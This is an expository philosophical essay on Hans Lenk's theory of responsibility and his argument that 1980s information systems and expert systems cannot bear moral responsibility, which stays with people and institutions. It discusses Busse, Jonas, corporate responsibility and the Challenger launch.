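# Hans Lenk on whether information systems and intelligent machines can bear moral responsibility

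## Lenk's concept of responsibility before he turned to computers

Hans Lenk (1935–2024) was a German philosopher of science and technology who held a chair at the University of Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003. In *On the death of Hans Lenk*, Armin Grunwald counts him among the pioneers of the ethics of technology in Germany because he was already working on ethical questions about engineering in the early 1970s. In 1989 Lenk published an essay on whether information systems can be morally responsible, and he concluded that responsibility stays with human beings and their institutions. The essay rests on a general account of what responsibility is and who can have it.

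### A relation that people ascribe

Responsibility, for Lenk, is not a property that sits in a person the way height does. It is a relation with several places, and people ascribe it to one another under norms they share. Lenk, in *What is Responsibility?* (2006), credits the logician J. M. Bocheński with having first treated responsibility as a relation in the sense of formal logic: somebody is responsible to someone for something. Lenk thought this right but too short. A claim about responsibility also needs a judge and a standard, and it needs some area of life in which the standard applies. That makes six places. Take an engineer who certifies airliners as fit to fly:

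- someone is responsible (the engineer, who is the *bearer* of responsibility)
- for something (the inspection, and what follows from a careless one)
- towards an addressee (the passengers and crew)
- before an authority that can judge or punish (the aviation regulator, or a court)
- by a criterion (the airworthiness rules)
- within a domain of action (aircraft maintenance).

The same party can fill two places. An employer may be owed a proper inspection by the engineer and also judge whether she has carried it out. But if a place is left empty, it becomes hard to tell what a claim of responsibility means. Lenk objected to talk of "the responsibility of the scientist" because it doesn't specify to whom the scientist is responsible, for what and by which standard.

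Lenk's fullest statement of this concept dates from 2020, so it may not exactly reflect his views in the 1980s. He says he probably first published its diagrams of the types of responsibility in 1982, and he refers to a longer treatment of the types from 1987. The division into types is therefore older than the essay on information systems, though the exact wording of the six-place list may not be.

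Lenk considered responsibility an ascription that depends on a system of norms and varies with context and culture. He also held that such ascriptions have considerable social reality, because many of the norms bind people whether or not they agree, and some carry penalties.

Lenk puts persons and corporations in the first place of the six-place relation, as bearers of responsibility. (The moral responsibility of companies is disputed, and he later discussed it at length.) The logic of the relation would also allow a dog or a thermostat there, so the restriction has to come from somewhere else.

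### One accident, several responsibilities

Filling the places in different ways gives different types of responsibility. The most basic is causal action responsibility, which people have for what they bring about. Lenk includes omissions as well as deeds. An inspector's work combines the two, since she has to act to stop a harm that would otherwise happen. Lenk thought this responsibility for prevention was especially characteristic of engineering.

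Role responsibility comes with a job, an office or a task. A contract, a statute, habit or an informal agreement can create it. Legal responsibility is the kind that courts can enforce. Lenk found it the hardest to chart because different branches of law use different concepts, and he still called his diagram of it provisional in 2020. Liability is a duty to answer or pay for damage, and it can fall on someone who did not cause the damage, as when parents answer for their young children. Lenk lists liability as a modified form of causal action responsibility but adds that it is probably a special case of legal responsibility.

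Universal moral responsibility, as Lenk calls it, arises when an action affects the well-being of other people or other living things. It applies equally to everyone in a comparable situation. He calls it "universal" to distinguish it from the moralities of particular groups, such as the Mafia, whose morality he describes as very strict. In his 2006 essay, he adds that nobody can postpone this responsibility, delegate it, or take it over for someone else.

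If the engineer signs the certificate without checking, a fault she would have found may combine with an unskilled pilot's mistake to bring the aircraft down. In that case her omission has helped cause the crash, she has failed in her job, and she has wronged the people on board. A court may convict her, and her employer may have to pay compensation even though no director went near the aircraft. According to the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, which outlines German work on the concept and uses the same scheme, the types of responsibility are different points of view on a case, so several can apply to it without double counting.

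An answer about one kind of responsibility therefore need not apply to another. Lenk's example is a principle of Japanese environmental law that let people harmed by pollution rely on a statistical link with nearby factories when they claimed damages. He thought this might be a workable legal strategy, but it would not establish moral guilt, because guilt requires that the accused caused the harm, and did so knowingly or at least negligently.

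These types of responsibility can conflict. Lenk mentions a firm that tells an engineer to discharge waste into the Rhine at night. Loyalty to an employer is a real role responsibility, but he generally ranks universal moral responsibility above it, and he puts the public good ahead of particular non-moral interests. He concedes that an engineer who follows this ranking may suffer for it.

If responsibility exists because people ascribe it under shared norms, it is not obvious how moral responsibility can bind everyone unconditionally, including people whose neighbours would never ascribe it to them. Lenk's reply draws on Kant. In the moral case, humanity serves as a kind of ideal court, and responsibility becomes an idealised ascription, presumably the one such a court would make. He admitted elsewhere that responsibility towards an abstraction remains a metaphor, however effective. The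 reply preserves universality, but the fourth place in the scheme then has no ordinary occupant, and Kant's idea of human dignity largely replaces the actual social norms that apply in the other cases.

### Describing, judging, and being able to act otherwise

Lenk distinguishes between descriptive and normative uses of the concept of responsibility. "The engineer was responsible for that aircraft" is descriptive when it reports that the job was hers, or that her omission was among the causes. It is normative when the speaker is reproaching her and calling her to account. In practice people mostly do both at once, which is why Lenk insisted on separating them in analysis. In *Technikbewertung* ("Technology assessment"), he and his regular co-author Matthias Maring tied the distinction to standpoints. An observer can establish that a person owes an account of her actions, while a judging authority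 can demand one. The distinction also supplied the title of their 1993 chapter, *Verantwortung*.

Lenk found support in two earlier philosophers, Roman Ingarden and Elisabeth Ströker, who had noticed that the parts of responsibility can easily occur separately. A person can have a responsibility and never take it up, be held responsible for something when she isn't, or take on a responsibility that was not hers. Ströker added that the parts are still morally connected, in that whoever has a responsibility ought to take it up, and others may in principle call that person to account for it.

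The normative use presumes that the person held morally responsible could have acted otherwise, and so was free to determine what she did. Lenk called this a normative presupposition, not a psychological finding, and held that ethics has to make it more or less independently of experience. But he still gave evidence a role. Once a community has decided that only beings with this capacity may be held to account, it has to ask whether a particular individual meets the condition, by criteria that ought to be checkable. He granted that in practice people can hardly ever check this without making value judgements.

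Lenk illustrates how the two steps fit together with the example of children, which he takes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie discussed a "straight rule" of responsibility, according to which people are responsible for all their intentional actions and only for those. Neither half of this rule holds. Under strict liability, the law makes people answer for damage they never intended. Children often act intentionally, yet adults regard them as only partly responsible, legally and morally. Whether a child meant to throw a stone is a question of fact, but answering it does not settle whether anyone should hold the child responsible for the window it broke.

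Lenk cites the German Civil Code to show how the law grades the presumption by age. Children under seven are not liable for damage they do, and those under eighteen are liable only within limits. The exact ages are conventions, and the law uses age as a rough sign that a person has free will.

So acting on purpose is not enough for full responsibility. The example does not show what more is needed. The ability to act otherwise is a demanding candidate, since philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anybody has it. Lenk avoids that argument by saying that we must presume the ability in a moral person. But if we presume it before we have evidence, we need a reason to presume it in one kind of being and not in another, and the scheme of six places does not give one. Lenk (1998), in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, describes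 in general terms the beings he had in mind. He calls humans "normative beings", set apart morally from other creatures by their capacity to bear responsibilities, and to recognise them consciously and accept them.

### The 1981 lecture and the exchange with Jonas

In the 1981 lecture *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* ("The challenge to ethics from technological power"), Lenk argued that the basic impulses of ethics had hardly changed, but that technology had drastically changed the conditions for applying them. People could now harm others far from where they acted, including future generations, and damage whole ecosystems beyond repair. Pollutants that were each harmless in small amounts could add up to a poisonous dose, so no single polluter could be held responsible for the result. Lenk also discussed computers as instruments, worrying that whoever combined enough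 personal data could gain technocratic control over the people concerned.

In the lecture, Lenk engaged mainly with Hans Jonas, whose book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (in English *The Imperative of Responsibility*) had come out in 1979. Jonas observed that traditional ethics was concerned with holding people responsible for what they had already done. He considered this a precondition of morality, but not yet morality itself. He wanted a concept of responsibility for what is still to be done, and he modeled it on parents' responsibility for their children. Because a child is vulnerable and depends on the parent's power, the parent has a duty to meet the child's needs. This duty does not depend on anyone having done wrong or on the child giving anything in return. Jonas argued that technology has made the living world and future humanity dependent on human power in the same way. He concluded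 that human beings have become trustees of both, and that their first duty is not to gamble with the continued existence of humankind.

Lenk accepted much of this. He agreed with Jonas that only human beings can have responsibility and that this distinguishes them morally. But he thought the older concept of responsibility already included this point, since for Kant, belonging to the realm of freedom is the same as bearing moral responsibility. He was less impressed by Jonas's new imperative, which he believed Kant could have endorsed. He also saw no reason to limit the objects of responsibility to living things, as Jonas did, because people have the power to ruin a landscape too.

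Lenk objected chiefly to the idea that ethics should move from the old concept of responsibility to the new one. He argued that people remain responsible for their own deeds. Large technical systems make this responsibility harder to bear and to assign, because side effects are difficult to foresee and many people contribute to them, but whoever caused the harm is still responsible even when the cause is hard to trace. A factory owner who poisons a river is responsible both for the poisoning and for failing to look after something in her power. Lenk therefore spoke of using two concepts together, one strict and narrow, the other wider and finer.

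In 2020, Lenk reported that Jonas had come to accept the correction in discussion with him. This is Lenk's own account, and the two may have been closer from the start than it implies. In passages Lenk quotes from the 1979 book, Jonas says that the old precepts of justice and honesty still hold for everyday dealings between people. But Jonas had demoted the backward-looking concept of responsibility, and Lenk's objection on that narrower point is a good one, because a duty of care for the future would mean little if nobody had to answer afterwards for neglecting it.

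Lenk foresaw that scientists might use the division between the two concepts as an all-purpose excuse to dodge their responsibility to society as a whole, a danger that a critic he quotes had linked to the theory of "halved responsibility". He replied that he meant the wider concept to make scientists more aware of their responsibility. He also tied this wider responsibility to people's positions, writing that power and knowledge create obligations, which are strongest where many people depend on a few specialists. He asked his audience to imagine a strike by the chemists and engineers who monitor the water supply. People in such positions can be held responsible even for failing to prevent harm.

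The lecture also challenged the belief that technology develops under its own momentum. Lenk granted that many inventions feed on one another and that often no individual can answer for the whole, but he did not assign responsibility to the process itself. He said that people ultimately shape technology through their actions, even if their contributions combine in very complex ways. Where no individual can answer for how a technique is applied, he argued, society and its representative decision-makers must do so collectively.

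## The essays of 1989 and 1990 on information systems

In the 1980s German computer scientists debated their own responsibility in *Informatik-Spektrum*, the journal of the German computing society (Gesellschaft für Informatik). Christiane Floyd asked there in 1985 where the limits of responsible computer use lay. In 1987 the journal printed a discussion piece, *Gibt es eine Ethik der Informatik?* ("Is there an ethics of computing?"). Lenk (1989) asked about the machines instead of their builders in *Können Informationssysteme moralisch verantwortlich sein?* ("Can information systems be morally responsible?").

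Lenk's essay took up eight pages of the journal's fifth issue that year. *Informatik und Verantwortung* ("Computing and responsibility"), by Rödiger, Coy and colleagues (1989), appeared later in the same issue. It came from a working group of the society and had fourteen signatories. The group's name, "Limits of a responsible use of information technology", was almost the same as Floyd's title. In 1990 the philosopher Rafael Capurro published *Ethik und Informatik*, on the challenge that computing posed to practical philosophy. Lenk's readers therefore met his question during a debate about professional duties, and his negative answer left those duties in place.

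### What expert systems did

At the time, "information system" meant a computer system that stored and processed data for an organisation. Expert systems were the kind that most readily raised Lenk's question of whether such a system could bear moral responsibility. To build one, a programmer questioned specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules of the form "if these findings are present, conclude this". A user then typed in the facts of a case. The program applied the rules whose conditions the facts met, added the conclusions to the facts, and repeated this until it reached a diagnosis or a recommendation.

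According to Busse's Tübingen dissertation in computer science, *Attribution von Verantwortung durch Metaphernanalyse* (1999), expert systems diagnosed illnesses and proposed medication, configured computer installations, taught students, and helped officials apply the law. The German rules on air pollution from large plants ran to several thousand pages, and Busse thought nobody could master them any longer without an expert system. In his view, these programs replaced experts, whether they advised another expert, served a layperson directly, or controlled a process with no human in between.

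It was natural to say that such a program decided, because the programmer had written general rules and the program used them to produce a recommendation for a patient the programmer had never heard of. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report that Cremers, Haberbeck and colleagues (1993) edited for the German engineers' association, Jürgen Seetzen counted deciding, along with calculating and drawing, among the "techniques of the mind" that computers were taking over. He wrote that only people had practised these techniques until the middle of the twentieth century.

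People made some of these decisions earlier. Busse observed that when designers model a situation for a computer, they tend to build their value judgements into threshold values, where nobody notices them any more. For example, somebody chose the reading above which a program recommends surgery instead of tablets.

### From deciding to being responsible

According to Busse, Lenk's essay discusses the philosophers William Bechtel and John Snapper, who both wrote in 1985 on whether a computer could be a person or act with intentions. Lenk kept to his negative answer afterwards. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), cites a 1994 text by Lenk among those denying that machines can be subjects of responsibility.

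One can infer an argument for this denial from Lenk's general theory, though he may have argued differently in the essay. In another article of the late 1980s, which Busse quotes, Lenk explained bearing responsibility as being ready, or open to being compelled, to answer to someone for something. Many expert systems could print out the rules behind a recommendation, which could look like answering for it, but the printout only showed how the recommendation came about. Someone who demands an account also wants to know whether those were the right rules to follow and expects an admission of fault if they were not, and the program could provide neither.

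Lenk distinguishes describing from judging. "The computer decided" is a description, and often a true one, if it means that the recommendation came from the program and not from anyone's deliberation about this patient. Reproaching the computer requires more than a true description. Lenk uses the example of children to show that even acting on purpose is not enough for full moral responsibility. So even if an expert system has purposes, perhaps because it pursues a diagnosis through a chain of questions, it does not follow that anyone may blame it.

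According to Lenk, information systems lack the ability to act otherwise and the capacity to recognise responsibilities and consciously accept them. A dosing program of the 1980s gives the same dose whenever a user enters the same facts, unless somebody changes its rules. That alone does not quite separate the program from a doctor, because a determinist would say something similar about her. Lenk replied that ethics must presume human freedom and need not prove it. The reason not to presume freedom in the program too is that it cannot recognise or accept responsibilities. A doctor can understand that she owes her patient care, and can take on that duty or shirk it. The program has a rule about milligrams, but nothing that corresponds to owing anybody anything. People can check this difference, as Lenk wanted, without first settling the dispute about free will.

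Stahl lists conditions that philosophers generally attach to responsibility, and an expert system comes closer to meeting some than others. It may contain some knowledge of what a drug will do, and if it controls an infusion pump, it has the power to change events. But it has no emotions, and it cannot be guided by fear of punishment or hope of reward. It does not recognise other beings as its equals or depend on morality to live among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the ordinary idea that people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. An expert system does not meet this description because it cannot act voluntarily.

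Stahl reports that Bechtel argues for the opposite view on the grounds that people may no longer be able to live up to ethical expectations, and perhaps only computers can. If the dosing program harms fewer patients than doctors do, hospitals have a strong reason to use it. But a thing can produce better results than a person without being answerable for them, so the argument bears more on whom or what to trust with a task than on whom to blame when it goes wrong.

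Seetzen wrote in the engineers' report that he could not see how products of artificial intelligence were to enter the dimension of responsible action. He also granted that there is no simple logical proof that machines could never equal human beings, because evolution had managed to produce human beings, though by a long and roundabout path. The argument from Lenk's theory does not rule out a responsible machine either. It shows that expert systems lack a capacity, but it would take a further argument to show that no machine could have it.

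### An invented case: the harmful dose

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an expert system for prescribing a strong antibiotic. Its rules, which two specialists worked out for adults with healthy kidneys, calculate the dose from body weight. The program does well on a surgical ward, and the hospital then extends it to the kidney ward without further tests. A doctor there enters a patient's weight and prescribes the dose on the screen. The program runs exactly as its programmer wrote it, but the patient's kidneys cannot clear the drug, and he loses his hearing.

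Lenk's six-place scheme lets us consider each candidate as the bearer of responsibility. The first candidate is the programmer, who is responsible towards the patients, by the standards of her profession, for leaving out a warning about kidney disease. She could have asked the specialists which patients their rules did not cover. If she did ask, and they told her that the rules suited all adults, they deserve most of the blame.

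The hospital is responsible for moving the program to the new ward. It owed its patients a test of the program there, and a court may hold it liable even if no director knew what the program could do.

The doctor wrote the prescription. Checking the dose is part of her job, and if nobody can delegate moral responsibility, she cannot hand hers to a program. But her guilt depends on what she could have done. If she knew that the patient had kidney disease and had a reference book within reach, she should have looked. If the hospital had ordered its staff to follow the program and allowed them only four minutes per patient, she was much less able to act otherwise, and the people who gave the order bear more responsibility. Lenk complained that people often misuse their limited role responsibilities to avoid moral responsibility. Someone who said "I only entered the weight" or "I only wrote the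 rules I was given" would be doing this.

"The computer is responsible for the overdose" is true if it means that the dose came from the program's calculation and not, say, from a nurse who misread a label. Investigators need this information to know where to look. "The computer is responsible for dosing on this ward" can also be true, as a description of how the hospital has divided up the work. To hold the machine morally responsible, however, we would have to say that it owed the patient something and should have been more attentive to him. A machine brought before a court could not defend itself or regret anything. Switching it off would protect the next patient without punishing anyone. If the hospital corrects the rules, the staff have learned from the accident, not the machine.

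Snapper takes the opposite view of such cases. In a chapter on computer-based medical decisions, he develops a model in which people can deem the computer responsible, as an agent, for certain kinds of errors. He wants to encourage doctors to use computers where appropriate, and proposes spreading responsibility and duty more widely so that nobody has to work out who caused what or who could have foreseen it. This aim is sensible, because a doctor who expects to be blamed for every fault in a program may refuse one that would have saved lives. But deeming the computer responsible does not help the deaf patient unless some person or fund pays compensation. If one does, the arrangement works like the Japanese pollution rule and leaves the question of guilt unresolved.

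There is also too little blame to assign in this case if everyone did reasonably well. Perhaps the specialists wrote down the limits of their rules, the programmer put them in the manual, the hospital handed out the manual, and the doctor missed one line of it at three in the morning. Each of them then deserves only mild blame, and their combined blame is too small for the injury. This shortfall is uncomfortable, but it does not make the program capable of guilt.

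### The essay of 1990

A year later Lenk returned to the subject in a collection on artificial intelligence edited by Bernhard Irrgang and Jörg Klawitter. The title of Lenk (1990), *Information zwischen Verantwortung und humaner Eigentätigkeit*, places information between responsibility and "humane Eigentätigkeit", roughly the activity that people carry out themselves in a way fit for human beings. The title alone is poor evidence that the essay argues for the 1989 thesis again.

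It does name a concern that others shared. The editors of the engineers' report asked whether people would lose experience and specialist knowledge at work, and how new knowledge could develop once artificial intelligence had automated the fields in which people used to acquire it. This matters for responsibility because a doctor who has worked out doses for ten years may notice that a figure on the screen is far too high, while one who has only ever copied them from the screen probably won't. Her hospital will still count on her to catch such errors. She is still capable of bearing responsibility, but she lacks part of what she needs to act responsibly.

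### Busse on "the computer is responsible"

Busse asked what people mean when they say that the computer, and not they, made the wrong decision. He set aside hardware faults and ordinary programming mistakes, which he thought could properly be called computer errors. He was interested in cases like that of the antibiotic, in which the computer follows its instructions correctly but the instructions turn out to be wrong for a situation that nobody foresaw. It is grammatical to say that a computer "is responsible", just as it is to say so of a falling stone that kills a hiker, but he held that responsibility in the proper sense always lies with human beings in such cases.

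Busse's thesis agrees with Lenk, but supports him less than it seems to, because it concerns only the computers of Busse's day. Busse excluded from the start the debate over whether machines might be conscious or be persons, arguing that nobody could build such a machine or would be able to in the medium term.

Lenk gave three reasons why those computers could not be responsible, and some are stronger than others. The first is that looking after somebody's interests requires empathy. But a nurse who feels nothing for her patients still has duties towards them, so a lack of empathy alone cannot exempt a machine. The second is that a responsible agent must be able to begin something new, whereas a computer that made "creative" decisions without traceable reasons would be broken. This argument suits a program made of written rules, and depends on people being able to trace what the program does.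 The third reason, which seems the best, is that a computer's reasoning is calculation, and calculation can settle only a small part of what people dispute when they call each other to account. In the hospital, for example, a computer can calculate the dose but not whether four minutes per patient was an acceptable policy.

Busse also criticised Lenk directly, in a chapter on what he called a prevailing opinion. Lenk was by then among the most cited German-language authors on responsibility, and Busse thought readers had adopted his scheme somewhat uncritically. His main complaint was that it used one relation to cover too many meanings. Someone responsible for a network's security has a duty to look after it, while someone responsible for its collapse has a duty to account for what happened. Lenk's scheme puts both in the same place, after the word "for". Busse linked the two meanings by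 arguing that people must give an account because they had a duty of care. He proposed replacing Lenk's one relation with eight, including causing, having a duty of care, being liable and being guilty.

Busse's complaint concerns the form of Lenk's theory more than its content, with which he found little fault, and Lenk's types of responsibility already separate much of what the single relation conflates. But Busse's notation has an advantage for the question of machines, which he does not mention. Only the relation of causing allows a "who or what", while the other seven allow only a person or a "who". The notation therefore includes a restriction that Lenk had to add to his scheme from outside, although including it does not justify it.

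A deeper objection concerns the distinction between describing and judging. Busse describes a sixty-year-old swimmer who has a heart attack and drowns while the lifeguard chats with another bather. Both of them do nothing, but only the lifeguard's inaction counts among the causes of the death, because of the lifeguard's duty. Busse concluded that we cannot pick out a human action or omission as a cause without relying on norms. If he is right, "the computer caused the overdose" is less neutral than it sounds. Any log of the night's events would include the program's calculation, but only somebody who thinks the hospital should have carried out a test on the kidney ward would notice that it was missing. An inquiry that confines itself to neutral facts will therefore tend to identify the machine as the cause and overlook the people.

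Busse didn't regard every appeal to the computer as an evasion. A doctor who says "the computer recommended it" may be justifying her decision on the grounds that she followed standards that experts had worked out and her hospital had adopted. Others can then discuss whether those standards were good. She may also be excusing herself on the grounds that the system had become too complex for her to understand. Busse worried about the kind of standard she would be invoking, which covers only what a machine can calculate. He considered this problem the real core of computer ethics.

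Busse noticed that people appeal to institutions in the same way as they appeal to computers. Someone who says "The ministry requires it" is also referring to rules they did not make, so Busse compared the "responsibility" of computers with that of organisations. He wanted to trace both back to individuals as far as possible. Lenk could not fully agree, since he holds that corporations can bear responsibility as well as persons. Like a dosing program, a company has no empathy and no consciousness of its own with which to accept a duty. If that is enough to rule out the program, Lenk needs to explain why it does not rule out the company.

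## Humans, companies and institutions as bearers of responsibility, from 1991

Lenk concluded in 1989 that responsibility stays with human beings and their institutions, but this leaves open which of them must answer when a computer's recommendation does harm. He and Matthias Maring edited the volume *Technikverantwortung* ("Responsibility for technology") in 1991 and worked on this question for more than a decade. In *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, they ask whether the programmer, the director of the computing centre, the entrepreneur or the politician is responsible, and they do not choose. They grant that the burden of responsibility may hardly seem bearable because such decisions are so far-reaching, but they hold that it exists all the same.

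Others thought that nobody could bear this responsibility. Klaus Haefner, a specialist in computing education, wrote in 1984 that individuals could no longer answer for how a complex expert system worked, and that this responsibility now lay in the systems. Bernd Beier, the president of a society for medical computer law, asked a hearing of the German parliament to introduce a "system responsibility". Lenk and Maring replied that this could settle insurance claims after computer errors, but would not bring the dead back to life and would hardly make anyone more careful. Lenk wrote in 1998 that a system cannot bear responsibility, and that people who located it there could all too easily claim that "the system did it" and shirk their own responsibility.

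That is a good reason to distrust the claim, but people can also use a true claim as an excuse. Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, come closer to an argument. They call it absurd to attribute moral responsibility to computer systems, because computers are not moral beings, but add in brackets that they still have to elaborate the thesis. In the 1998 essay, Lenk had reserved that term for humans, who are, "so to speak, the moral beings", and whose responsibility extends to other creatures and ecosystems.

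### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

Lenk distrusted the search for a single culprit. In 1984 he wrote that the head of a nuclear power station could take responsibility for a meltdown only formally, since resigning afterwards would help nobody. A physicist from Jülich sent him a furious letter, insisting that the law already made engineers answerable for controlling such accidents. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the authorities dismissed the head of the plant. Lenk retold the story in his chapter of *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* ("Responsibility in science"), which Mieg, Lenk and Parthey (2020) edited, and compared the search for a scapegoat to a ritual of powerlessness.

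He wanted to replace sole responsibility with co-responsibility in such cases. He and Maring illustrate the problem with a story about a village of wine-growers who agreed to thank their clergyman with a barrel of wine, to which each would add two litres of his best. When they tapped the barrel at the celebration, it contained only water. Each grower had presumably assumed that nobody would notice his water in the others' wine.

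Lenk and Maring deny that moral responsibility can be divided as damage can. If there were fifty growers and the missing wine was worth 1,000 marks, each could pay twenty marks, but none could plead that he was guilty of only a fiftieth of the deception. People can still share responsibility, and some can have more of it than others. Lenk and Maring call it "a function of power, influence and knowledge", which increases with a person's formal authority and position in an organisation. We can say that a director bears more responsibility than a clerk, but not that she bears 70 per cent of it. Delegating a task does not relieve her of responsibility, and following her order does not generally excuse the clerk.

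This formula is hard to combine with the claim that responsibility does not dwindle as more people take part. When a committee decides by majority vote, each vote matters less the more members there are, so if responsibility follows influence, each member's responsibility should shrink too. Lenk called this result "Large Committee Irresponsibility" and wanted to rule it out. In 1998 he admitted that much work remained on combining the two ideas. He and Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser to North Carolina, had begun to model people's positions in a decision system mathematically.

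Knowledge may offer a solution. A member who knows of a dangerous fault knows it equally well in a committee of five or fifty, so she has the same duty to speak up, even though she has less power to decide the vote in the larger committee.

Large groups may also make worse decisions. Lenk mentions a study of American expeditions to Mount Everest, which found that the groups made riskier decisions than their members would have made alone. He and Maring recommend outside experts, review boards and an official devil's advocate inside the firm.

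Computers can add to the responsibility of the people who control them. In *Conclusion*, Lenk (1999) gives six reasons why the scope of human responsibility has expanded, including a "rising technocratic tendency on the part of information systems", which covers threats to privacy. On Lenk's own formula, the people who run these systems gain power and knowledge, and so become more responsible. The formula helps less when control is widely spread. In 2020 Lenk asked who was responsible for the information on the internet, and he could not yet see a workable ethics for worldwide information systems.

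### The launch of Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after take-off, killing seven astronauts. A rubber sealing ring had become brittle in the cold and cracked. The day before, two engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket, had told NASA that the rings would break below freezing point and had protested against the launch. One was the engineers' project leader and the other was Roger Boisjoly, the firm's expert on sealing rings. Robert Lund, the deputy head of the engineering department, supported them until his superior, Jerry Mason, told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Lund then approved the launch, and NASA's project leader authorised it. Morton Thiokol later moved the two engineers to another department, which they regarded as a kind of punishment.

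Lenk and Maring use the case to ask whether managers decide by different criteria from engineers, and whether responsibility lay with everybody involved, NASA as a body, or each person to a certain degree. They give no verdict, concluding that such questions are complicated. Lenk answers the first question in his 1998 essay, where he argues that technology and business have no separate ethics, because the same decisions usually fall under both. So Lund had the same duty to the crew whether he decided as an engineer or as a manager, though his role might have affected which figures he looked at first.

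The formula of power, influence and knowledge also allows a firmer verdict than Lenk and Maring give. Boisjoly knew of the danger but had little power, and he used what power he had. Lund and Mason also knew of it and could have withheld the firm's consent. NASA had received the engineers' warning and could have postponed the launch. The heaviest responsibility therefore lies with those who knew enough and could have stopped the launch. They are not excused by the fact that the sealing ring directly caused the explosion.

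The case also shows how easily people can pass on responsibility before anything has gone wrong. Lund could tell himself that the decision was now up to management, and NASA's project leader could tell himself that the manufacturer had consented.

### What a company can answer for

Asking whether NASA alone was responsible assumes that an organisation can be responsible apart from its members. Lenk and Maring believe it can, and argue that organisations act in a "secondary" sense. When members of a parliament vote, their individual actions together count as an action of the parliament. This is a kind of social fiction, since it depends on people recognising it, but the resulting law has real effects. Companies act in the same way, and Lenk and Maring argue that they have a secondary moral responsibility alongside that of their members, which it does not replace.

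Lenk and Maring's main example is Manville, an American firm that produced asbestos in the 1930s. It knew the material was making its workers ill and did not tell them. By the time the victims could take legal action, the firm had an entirely new board. Lenk and Maring say nobody can hold the new directors personally responsible for what their predecessors did, but suggest that the firm remained morally responsible. In the end, Manville had to stay in business and use its profits to compensate the victims and their families.

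The example does not settle whether the firm was still to blame. One could say that the new directors had a duty to pay old debts out of the firm's money, as they would have had to repay an old loan, which would be liability without guilt. To show that the firm was still to blame, Lenk and Maring would have to explain what blame adds once the victims have their money. Part of the answer may be that the victims were owed an admission that the firm had wronged them, which only someone speaking for the firm could make.

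The American philosopher Peter French went further, and called a chapter of his 1984 book "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's own. French concluded that a company is a moral person because, when its employees decide according to this structure, it acts on reasons and intentions that need not be those of any employee.

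Lenk rejects that conclusion. In his 2020 chapter he says that companies have moral responsibility but that we should not think of them as moral persons on the model of legal persons, though he considers the point open to discussion. He agrees with French on much else. Garrett (1989) attributes to French and Patricia Werhane the thesis that a company's moral responsibility sometimes cannot be redistributed to individuals, even in principle. Lenk likewise thinks that collective responsibility may not always reduce to individual responsibility "without remainder".

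Lenk and Maring even adopt French's proposal for punishing companies by public shaming. French called it the "Hester Prynne sanction", after the heroine of *The Scarlet Letter*, who has to wear a sign of her adultery. Lenk and Maring's example of successful public pressure is the consumer boycott that stopped an oil company from sinking its Brent Spar platform in the Atlantic in 1995. The dispute is therefore more about what a company is than about how to treat one. Lenk connects personal responsibility with human dignity, and presumably did not want to ascribe dignity to companies.

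### Why a company and not a computer

If only humans are moral beings, but companies can still bear moral responsibility, then computers could also bear it without being moral beings. Lenk and Maring cannot simply appeal to the computer's lack of a body or a mind either. They write that moral responsibility does not depend directly on physical properties or biological criteria alone, and that the central problem is not whether companies are persons in a metaphysical sense. Someone who thinks computers can bear responsibility could make the same points about computers.

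Their texts support a better answer. They hold that secondary action is empty without the primary action of individuals, and that corporate responsibility is empty without the personal responsibility of the people involved. A company has no mind of its own, but it meets the conditions for responsibility through its directors, who can understand an accusation, admit fault in the company's name, and change how it works. A computer has no members who could do this for it, and its programmer can apologise only for herself or her firm.

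In their essay on technology assessment, Lenk and Maring ask whether there is a moral responsibility above the level of individuals, perhaps one that belongs to expert systems themselves, but they answer only for companies. In 2002 they defend the moral responsibility of companies and soon afterwards dismiss that of computers, without comparing the two. They come closest to a comparison when they remark that information systems are not social beings.

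A hospital's rules make the director's signature count as an act of the hospital, and she knows this when she signs. Human actions also make up an expert system's recommendation, since specialists supplied the rules and a programmer wrote them down. But the recommendation is not a secondary action, because no rule makes the programmer's work count as an act of the program. Lawmakers could introduce such a rule and appoint people to speak and decide for the program. The arrangement would then amount to a small company that owns a computer, and these people would be the ones who could understand and answer an accusation.

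A harder test of the asymmetry between companies and computers is an imaginary company with no staff, whose software buys, sells and replies to complaints unsupervised. The law might still treat it as a company, but on Lenk and Maring's account it would have no real moral responsibility. They can therefore defend a distinction between organisations with people who can answer for them and everything else, but not one between companies and computers in general.

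Lenk and Maring also say that the point of holding companies responsible is to influence their behaviour. This supports the asymmetry between companies and machines less well. Public shaming works on a company because people in it care about its reputation or sales, and it would have had no effect on a 1980s expert system. But if a machine did change its behaviour in response to blame, this consideration would favour holding it responsible.

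In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit defends corporate responsibility with an argument that could also apply to machines. He claims that companies are conversable agents, roughly, agents that others can reason with and hold to what they say, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. Neither premise refers to human members. Lenk's account requires them, so it gives him a firmer basis than Pettit's for excluding machines.

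One weakness in Lenk's position is that he and Maring repeatedly hedge by calling corporate responsibility "moral" or "analogous" to moral responsibility. If it is only analogous, they need to explain why a machine could not have something analogous too, and they do not. Lenk's 2020 list of types of responsibility includes "system responsibility", which can mean responsibility for a system or responsibility borne by one. Only the first meaning fits what he wrote in 1998.

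### Priority rules

If people and companies can both be responsible, and people also have duties that come with their jobs, these responsibilities will sometimes conflict. Lenk and Maring drew up rules for deciding which comes first. In *Engineering, Management, and Ethics* they announce ten rules and list seventeen. The 2002 paper has fifteen, and Lenk's 2020 chapter has twenty, some of which protect the freedom and living conditions of future generations. The first four come from Werhane's work on business ethics, and put individuals' basic rights before the avoidance of harm, and the avoidance of harm before usefulness. The later rules hold only until a weightier moral obligation overrides them. Three of these bear directly on machines and the people who make them:

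- Universal moral responsibility generally comes before the responsibilities of a role or task.
- Direct, personal moral responsibility comes before the secondary responsibility of a company.
- Safety comes before technical and economic considerations.

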